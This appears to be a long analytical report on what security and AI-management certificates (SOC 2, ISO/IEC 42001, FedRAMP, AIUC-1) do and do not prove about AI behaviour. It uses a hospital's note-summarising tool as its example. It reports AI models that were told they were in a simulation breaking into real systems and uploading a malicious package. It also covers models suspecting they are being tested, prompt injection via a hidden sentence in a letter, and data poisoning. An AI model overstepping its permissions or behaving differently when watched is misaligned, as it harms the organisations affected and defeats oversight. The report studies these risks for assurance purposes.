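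One rule did more harm than a missing rule would have. The 2016 edition of the tax standard still required people to change their passwords at regular intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. An organisation that might have dropped the practice had to keep it. The Israeli survey, carried out in 2020 and 2021, still gave periodic password resets as an example of a strong password policy.

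The study also found that New York City's compliance team spent about four months preparing for one inspection under the tax standard, with help from several technicians. Another of the researchers' partners had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance. All four experts had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist. The researchers cite earlier reports of companies that tidy up before an audit and neglect security until the next one, and of companies that rearranged their networks to give auditors less to inspect.

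None of this shows that the organisations would have been safer without the standards. The researchers didn't count breaches or use a comparison group, and four experts is a small number. New York also rejected two of the findings because it already did more than the standard required, for example by encrypting whole tax records. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 give companies more freedom to leave out controls, so they should cause fewer mistakes like the password rule, but companies can also use that freedom to omit useful controls.

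Defenders of compliance reply that most companies would not replace an audit with something better. A start-up with ten employees may have no list of who can log in to its database. Preparing for a SOC 2 audit makes someone write that list and take responsibility for it. Large organisations can treat the standard as a minimum, and *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes some that added their own measures to fill gaps in the rules.

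The evidence that a baseline of security controls helps is fairly good. Besides the Israeli results, Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that could be attacked from the internet, compared with none without the controls. The evaluation shows what the controls can do when applied properly, but not that a certificate holder has applied them properly or that the controls would stop an attacker with a stolen password.

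Defenders also argue that a certificate gets the security team a budget. A manager who can't persuade the board to pay for better logging may succeed if a large customer won't sign without a SOC 2 report. This is plausible because the British longitudinal survey found that organisations tend to improve after a harmful incident, and a customer's deadline is a much less damaging prompt. In Pye Tait's survey, 86% of users thought that Cyber Essentials had improved senior managers' understanding of the risks, and 76% had taken security measures beyond those it required. But these figures are self-reported, and companies that had never been certified were about as confident in their security. Nobody seems to have measured whether the extra money goes into better defences or into preparing for the next audit.

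The critics are right that a company can comply fully and still have serious security weaknesses, and there is good reason to believe that audits shift effort towards whatever auditors check. There is much less support for their larger claim that companies would be safer without audits. That claim is most plausible for a skilled team that loses months to paperwork, and least plausible for a young company that had no security routine until a customer asked for a report.

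## What existing certificates tell a buyer of AI

Suppose the patient-records service the hospital wants to buy has a new AI model that summarises a patient's notes for the doctor. The hospital still needs to know who can log in to the database, but it also has to consider that a summary might leave out an allergy. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives it some evidence about the logins. Many vendors now offer a certificate for the AI as well, against ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 as the first international standard for managing AI.

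### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 27001, and its requirements are also in clauses 4 to 10 (Schellman, *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained*, 2024). As with ISO/IEC 27001, the company sets its own scope and objectives and checks its choice of controls against Annex A, which in ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives.

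| Objective | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Having a written AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Giving staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Recording what data and computing a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing the effects on individuals |
| System life cycle | 9 | Testing a system and monitoring it in use |
| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
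| Information for others | 4 | Planning how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keeping to a system's intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Checking that suppliers act responsibly |

A company seeking ISO 42001 certification can exclude a control if it gives a reason in its Statement of Applicability. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, therefore goes slightly too far in writing that certification requires compliance with all 38 controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

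Impact assessment is the control that comes closest to the hospital's worry. It requires the company to work out and record how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. For the summariser, the company might record that leaving out an allergy could kill a patient, that the risk is greatest with long files, and that doctors must therefore be able to open the original notes.

The certifier's auditor would ask for the company's procedure, pick a few AI systems and read their assessments. The auditor would check whether someone with authority approved the summariser's assessment before launch, whether the allergy problem was added to the company's list of risks, and, if the engineers switched to a different model last month, whether anyone revised the assessment. The auditor might also open the product to see whether the link to the original notes exists.

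The auditor can do all of this without measuring how often the summariser misses an allergy. Annex A has a control on testing, so a certified company will normally have defined tests and pass criteria, but the company chooses both. If the company allows the summariser to miss 3% of allergies and it misses 2% in the company's own test, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the control worked. ISO/IEC 42001 has no threshold for missed allergies, biased answers or dangerous instructions, and a certifier doesn't have to test any model against any such threshold before issuing a certificate.

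### The rules for certifiers

The audit cycle is the same as for ISO/IEC 27001. According to Sigman, who works for the certifier Schellman, stage 1 usually takes one or two days and stage 2 one to three weeks. IBM completed the process for Granite, its family of AI models, in under three months.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets rules for the certifiers. The final version came out in July 2025, after Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had all obtained their first certificates. An auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, including or alongside at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. Someone with that background can tell whether an impact assessment is thorough, but it is much harder to judge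 whether a laboratory has tested an advanced model properly, and one year of AI-related work may not be enough. The rules partly address this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning and the client's products.

The independence rules are stricter than the experience rules. A certifier can't outsource the certification work, advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and a few firms do much of the business. Schellman, for example, certified Amazon, Anthropic and IBM.

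Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The audit can go ahead without this material unless the certifier decides that it can't do an adequate audit, in which case the client must first give access. A buyer won't learn from the certificate what was withheld, so it is worth asking the vendor.

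The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. IBM's announcement, though not a product label, shows why this is needed. IBM wrote that its certification validates that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI", which a customer could easily read as an assessment of the model.

### Who holds a certificate, and for what

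In November 2024, Amazon became the first major cloud provider to announce an ISO 42001 certificate. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified in March 2025, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit found no nonconformities. IBM's audit found none either. These results are less impressive than they look, because companies have little reason to announce audits that found problems.

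The table gives the scopes that companies publish. Microsoft's scopes come from its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* and a July 2025 company announcement, and Salesforce's from its *ISO 42001:2023*.

| Company | Published scope |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
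| Salesforce | Its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI |
| IBM | The Granite models |
| Anthropic | Listed for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API |

ServiceNow and Oracle America have certificates too, according to Elmer (2025), in *ServiceNow achieves ISO certification for its AI management system*, and Oracle.

The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate takes some effort to establish. Anthropic's announcement (2025) describes policies, testing, transparency and oversight, but doesn't name the products or teams that Schellman audited. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certificate's entry without giving its scope. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate for commercial products and links to another page for consumer users. A buyer needs the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through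 its Trust Center.

OpenAI doesn't list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on either of its main compliance pages. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, covers SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 and government schemes. The *Trust Portal* adds ISO/IEC 27017 and 27018. These pages may be out of date, so a buyer can ask OpenAI whether it has the certificate. Even if it doesn't, that would be weak evidence about the safety of its models.

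The status page is also useful because it shows coverage for each product. Two of OpenAI's eight enterprise products, ChatGPT Business and the agent platform Presence, have only two of the three listed security and privacy documents.

### "Built on certified AI"

Suppose the hospital's vendor runs its summariser on a model rented through Amazon Bedrock and describes the feature in its sales slides as "built on ISO 42001 certified AI". The hospital might assume that someone has checked the summaries.

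AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* describes the certificate as covering Amazon's "AI management process" for the listed services, and warns customers that using those services does not certify them. If a vendor uses one of the services to build a product for doctors, Amazon's certificate does not cover the vendor's decision to use a model on medical records, its instructions to the model or the screen it shows the doctor. In its guide for customers, AWS makes them responsible for defining their own scope and proving their own conformity.

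The model may also come from another company. Amazon's auditors could look at how Amazon selects and supervises that supplier, but they wouldn't audit how the supplier trained the model. The certificate may not cover other parts of the vendor's system on Amazon's cloud either. AWS lists dozens of services under its other ISO certificates, including storage and email, while Patil reports four under ISO/IEC 42001.

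The hospital should ask whether the vendor has its own certificate and whether the scope includes the summariser. More importantly, it should ask for the impact assessment and the test results, including how many records were tested, how many contained an allergy, how often the summary missed it, and which version of the model produced the summaries. If the vendor has a certificate but can't answer, the certificate hasn't helped the hospital with its main worry. Some sellers share more than the certificate. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers read the audit report for Copilot.

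### The EU AI Act

A certificate doesn't settle whether a product is legal in the European Union either. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include software that helps to diagnose patients. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only to European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. It doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC wrote as an international standard for general use.

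The EU AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and sets requirements for each high-risk AI system, including its accuracy and robustness. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 could follow all its own rules and still sell a system that the Act doesn't allow.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a separate quality management standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, and released a draft for comment in October 2025. Even after the Commission cites it, EN 18286 would support a presumption of conformity only with the duty to run a quality management system. Other standards in preparation cover subjects such as risk management. Much of the paperwork for ISO/IEC 42001 should still be reusable. Sigman warns that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee legal compliance and recommends building the law's requirements into the management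 system from the start.

### AI in a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 auditors can already examine some controls over AI. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* suggests restricting access to a model's code and data, logging its behaviour and keeping a record of every version. The optional processing integrity category matters much more to a buyer of the summariser than to a buyer of an ordinary database, because a summary can be incomplete, for example by leaving out an allergy.

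In October 2026, the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the draft includes points of focus on:

- AI governance and automated decisions
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input to make a model ignore its instructions
- data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the data a model learns from
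- management of training data, and telling users when AI produced an output

The AICPA is accepting comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although auditors can adopt them earlier. Most buyers will therefore wait until 2028 for a report that uses them.

Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* confirms that points of focus remain optional, so a company with an AI product could still have only weak controls against prompt manipulation. The auditor would have to decide whether that mattered.

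How the company words its controls will matter even more. If one vendor's control is "staff review the risk of prompt manipulation every year", the auditor looks for the minutes of a meeting. Suppose a second vendor promises to run 500 known attacks against the summariser every month and to block a release if more than five succeed. The auditor can then check the monthly results, look for releases that should have been blocked, and describe any failures in the report. That report would contain evidence about how the model behaves, although the vendor would still have picked the attacks and the limit of five.

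A SOC 2 report could therefore end up telling a buyer more about a model than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does.

### FedRAMP's priority lane for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services that federal employees would use routinely. It asked for business features such as single sign-on, and for guarantees that a provider would keep agencies' data separate. The priority affects how soon FedRAMP reviews a product, but the review is still a security review. None of the 46 indicators for FedRAMP 20x tests whether a model gives correct answers, refuses dangerous requests or stays within its instructions.

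OpenAI's status page lists government versions of ChatGPT and its API at both the Low and Moderate FedRAMP levels. A health agency can use that listing as evidence about whether outsiders could read the patient data its staff type in. The agency still has to test whether ChatGPT summarises the data correctly before it issues an authority to operate (ATO), because the listing doesn't cover accuracy.

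Security and behaviour partly overlap. If an AI assistant can open patient files and send email, a sentence hidden in an incoming letter might trick it into sending a file to a stranger. A FedRAMP assessor may well examine the assistant's permissions, which limit the damage. But an agency shouldn't assume that anyone has tested this attack unless the assessor's findings describe the test.

### The 2026 break-ins

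Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

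Anthropic had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025. Its announcement listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the certified framework. One can fairly ask whether the audit should have caught either fault, the connection or the recklessness.

An auditor had some chance of catching the connection if the test environments were in scope. Anthropic lists the certificate for its commercial products, which may or may not include internal test systems. If they were included, the auditor could have asked how staff make sure that a test is cut off from the internet, and a missing procedure would have been an obvious finding. A single wrong setting is much harder to find. If a company runs 1,000 such tests a year and four have a live connection by mistake, an auditor who samples 25 tests has only about a 10% chance of picking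 any of the four. Even then, the auditor would have to inspect the network settings, because the paperwork would presumably describe the test as isolated.

The ISO/IEC 42001 audit wasn't designed to find the recklessness. Finding it requires putting the model in a situation where the evidence conflicts with its instructions and watching what it does. An auditor could ask whether Anthropic runs such tests and whether anyone acts on the results, but would not run them. The first audit also took place before January 2025, and Mythos 5 came later. A certificate carries over to new models without a fresh certification, and the yearly surveillance audits look at the management system and a sample of the Annex A controls.

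The standard is more useful after an incident. A certified company has to correct a failure and deal with its cause. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace incidents that seriously harmed people to the part of the management system responsible. The certifier should therefore ask at the next surveillance audit what Anthropic changed about its test environments and how it knows the change works, and a customer can ask Anthropic the same questions now.

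This doesn't make the certificate false, since Anthropic could have had every process the standard requires and still made the mistake. But nobody had certified that Claude would behave cautiously in an unfamiliar situation, even if a buyer took the certificate as evidence of that.

### The case for governance first

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that testing is of little use in a badly run company. The company has to decide what the system is for, which failures matter and how many are acceptable before it can interpret a test result. It also has to record which version was tested and give someone the authority to stop a release. If the hospital's vendor can't say which model was running last Tuesday, nobody can tell whether an excellent test score from March applies to that model.

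They can also point out that AI products change faster than any certifier could test them. A vendor may replace its model several times during a three-year certificate. Each replacement makes the old scores less relevant, while a habit of testing every new version remains useful after each change. A single pass mark would also be hard to set, because a summariser for medical notes and a tool for writing advertisements need very different pass marks.

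The break-ins partly support this argument. They happened during tests, and the misconfiguration was the kind of failure that good management is supposed to prevent. More testing under the same conditions could have caused more break-ins. Companies need strong procedures before they test dangerous abilities.

The argument supports having a management standard, but it doesn't justify treating the certificate as evidence that a model is safe. Good governance should produce test results, and a company that has them can show them to its customers. EY CertifyPoint (2026), which issued Google Cloud an ISO 9001 certificate for quality management, warns that it gives no assurance about how well the certified organisation performs. The same caution applies to certificates for AI management systems.

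ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product-certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, so the product's reviewers don't have to repeat the audit of the company's management. They could then spend their time on the product. For the hospital, that would mean running the summariser on records with known allergies and counting how many of the allergies it missed.

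## What a certificate of AI safety would have to test

No existing scheme requires a certifier to test the hospital's summariser like this. Someone designing one would have to decide what to certify, what counts as a pass, how much the reviewer can see, how long the result stays valid, who does the review and who pays. The cloud schemes have rules on all of this for security, but only some of those rules suit AI.

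### Company, model or product

SOC 2 auditors examine the controls around a service, ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers examine a company's management system, and FedRAMP examines one cloud service within a boundary. FedRAMP's scope is the closest to what the hospital needs, because the summariser consists of a model, the vendor's instructions to it, the software that picks which notes it reads, and the screen the doctor sees. If the software never sends the model the page where a nurse recorded a penicillin allergy, even a very good model will leave the allergy out, and a certificate for the model alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

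But a product certificate does not cover harm that happens before there is a product. Claude's break-ins happened during the developer's own tests. Customers would also never receive a certificate for the AI agents that developers use internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

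*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. It warns of "abstraction errors", such as drawing conclusions about the whole organisation from a test of one component.

The hospital and a government worried about dangerous models probably need different certificates, because an auditor could spend a year examining Anthropic without learning anything about the nurse's missing page.

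### What counts as a pass

The cloud schemes let the company under review set much of the threshold it must meet. That is tolerable for access controls because a buyer can read, understand and judge a rule such as closing a departing employee's account within a day.

The hospital could agree on a similar number for the summariser. It might measure how often doctors miss an allergy when they skim the same notes, and require the software to do better. Nobody has such a number for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too "high-level and imprecise" to verify. Cotra, who works in the field that would verify such claims, thinks outside investigators should concentrate for now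 on producing evidence. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was still working on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards" (UK AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

Some AI companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SOC 2 auditors would rarely disagree in this way about when a former employee's account was closed.

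### How much the reviewer sees

A SOC 2 auditor reads records, interviews staff and samples cases. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI audits. Outsiders can use the level to learn how much an auditor saw and therefore how far to trust the conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
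| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
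| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

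At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor could conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but readers would learn little from this about the rest of the company.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers get. The auditor would typically conclude that the company's test results are reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure for this model.

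At AAL-3, the auditor watches the company make major decisions and can look into anything. The auditor's conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can still shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic and draws on arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

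They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

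AAL-1 is a low level of assurance by accountants' standards. It gives only limited assurance, while a SOC 2 examination is supposed to give reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

METR's tests of new Claude models in 2026 roughly matched AAL-1. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR signed off on them.

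Access improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

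An auditor can get deeper access without the public seeing more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore got something closer to a SOC 3 summary than to a full SOC 2 report.

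### What METR could and couldn't conclude

An earlier METR review is an example of an outside opinion on a model's behaviour. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The argument rested on eight main claims, one of which was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

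The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

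A clean SOC 2 opinion means that the auditor found the controls well designed and working. METR reached a reassuring conclusion without being able to say that, relying mainly on AI's limited capabilities. It is as if a SOC 2 auditor had written that the hospital's data was probably safe because no burglar in the area could pick the lock. The hospital would still need to know how soon that might change. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The main reason for METR's reassurance may therefore not last long.

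Of the four opinions a SOC 2 auditor can give, a disclaimer would probably have been the closest to METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards, because the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion. But a disclaimer would have left out METR's best guess and the reason for it, which were the most useful parts of the review. A certificate has the same problem, because it shows only that a company passed.

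The review was also "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it did neither. Anthropic had also accepted criticism in May, when METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Still, readers can't know whether a company with a veto has ever used it.

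### How long the result lasts

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years, and a SOC 2 report usually covers one. METR published its summary of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its summary of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. A one-year certificate issued for Mythos 5 in June would still have had seven months left when Mythos 5.2 arrived in November.

Companies also change their cloud software constantly, but the rule about leavers usually still applies after an update. Retraining a model may change its behaviour, and even a new sentence in the vendor's instructions could change which allergies the summariser mentions.

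Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with automated monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. This seems right, but someone has to decide which changes are major. FedRAMP lets the provider decide whether a change is "transformative". That is risky for AI because a vendor may not know that a small edit has changed the model's behaviour until someone tests the model.

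For a narrow product, rerunning the whole test before every release would be simpler. Once experts have marked the allergies in a few thousand records, software can test a new version overnight. The vendor shouldn't see all the records, or it could tune the summariser to do well on them without improving it for other patients.

### Who reviews and who pays

Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company pay its auditor at the lower levels, as in the cloud schemes, but with added safeguards. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors also need accreditation, more than one source of income and a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay, and an oversight body can inspect the audit itself. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly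 auditor, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

The weakest safeguards therefore apply to the audits that companies can buy today. The Gujarat experiment suggests that how auditors are paid affects even a simple measurement, and an AAL-1 auditor has to use far more judgement. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Some of them come from organisations that test or certify AI and could benefit if auditing grows.

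METR evaluated Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 under unpaid agreements, but forgoing a fee does not remove every form of dependence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

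The most serious problem is that Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner. METR can still hurt Anthropic by publishing what it finds, and its reviews have been more critical than most SOC 2 reports. But its independence depends on its current staff, and a certification scheme also has to work when reviewers are less scrupulous.

Customers could also split the cost of an audit. If 500 hospitals used the same summariser, a $1 million audit would cost each of them $2,000, and the auditor would answer to the people relying on the result. But each hospital would rather let the other 499 pay. A government could solve this by charging every AI company a fee and assigning the auditors itself, as in Gujarat, if it had staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one.

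### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certificate called AIUC-1 in 2025. It covers AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or changing a booking. The most detailed independent assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser.

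AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An accredited auditor collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC runs these tests before the final audit to find problems such as unsafe tool use and harmful outputs. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and the full audit every year. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI now offers the certificate too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

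This is an advance on ISO/IEC 42001, because testers attack the product and record what happens. The tests are also repeated quarterly, about as often as new versions of Mythos come out. But Zeltser warns that some of the safety and society controls depend on judgement, and that a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone.

The vendor also chooses what to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The hospital's vendor could certify an agent that books appointments and put the logo next to the summariser, which the audit didn't cover, so a buyer should ask which agent, model version, tools and data were audited. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results too, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

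Zeltser's biggest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. Co-founder Rune Kvist often compares AIUC with the insurers who developed crash tests, and told Fortune (2025) that Toyota isn't the one that does the crash testing.

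The insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked, but only for losses that a policy covers, up to the policy's limit. If the limit were $1 million, AIUC would lose the same amount whether an agent did $1 million of damage or $100 million. An insurer also learns from claims, which arrive slowly and may never arrive if nobody traces the harm to the agent. Kvist's comparison is also imperfect, because Toyota doesn't hire the crash testers, whereas an AIUC-1 vendor picks its own auditor.

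In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC lacks an outside body with independence rules and peer review, and the AICPA could fill that role. But the AICPA was still trying to stop accountants from rubber-stamping SOC 2 reports. An accountant who can't spot a fake board meeting will struggle to judge whether an attack on an AI agent was realistic.

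Companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry can now display the AIUC-1 mark. The Alliance cites AIUC's quarterly testing and hasn't added a separate behavioural test.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

When a company closes an account, the account rejects every password, so an auditor can check it with one login attempt. A model's correct answers don't guarantee that its next answer will be correct. The model may report a penicillin allergy correctly in 1,000 files and leave it out of the next because the nurse used an unusual abbreviation.

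Suppose a certifier runs the summariser on 3,000 independent records and it never misses an allergy. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital group that summarises 2,000 such records a day could still miss about two allergies a day.

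| Independent tests, no failures | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Possible misses a day in 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

Testing the summariser on 30,000 records would be expensive but possible. To rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe, a certifier would need three million realistic trials without a failure, and for some catastrophes nobody knows how to run a realistic trial.

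The tests also have to be independent. If the certifier made the 3,000 records by rewording 100 patients' files 30 times each, and the summariser's mistakes depend on the patient rather than the wording, the 3,000 records amount to only 100 tests. A perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%.

Even thousands of tests can provide limited assurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, had to undergo more than 5,000 simulated attacks for its AIUC-1 certificate, covering safety, security, reliability and privacy. If 5,000 attacks were split evenly among these four areas and the agents withstood every one, each area would have 1,250 tests, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 400. Many of the attacks are probably variations on one another, which would make the assurance weaker.

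Attackers increase the risk because they don't choose their inputs at random. Even if an attack has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, someone who can automate 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against attackers, an agent's permissions matter more to the hospital than the agent's average score, and auditors already know how to test permissions.

### Models that suspect a test

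A SOC 2 auditor largely avoids staged behaviour by looking at records of ordinary days. Staff can be on their best behaviour during the auditor's visit, but they can't change whether they closed a departed employee's account on time months earlier. Tests of AI models usually happen live, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Those results aren't necessarily wrong, because a model can consider the possibility and still behave normally, but a certifier can rarely assume that the model believed the situation was real.

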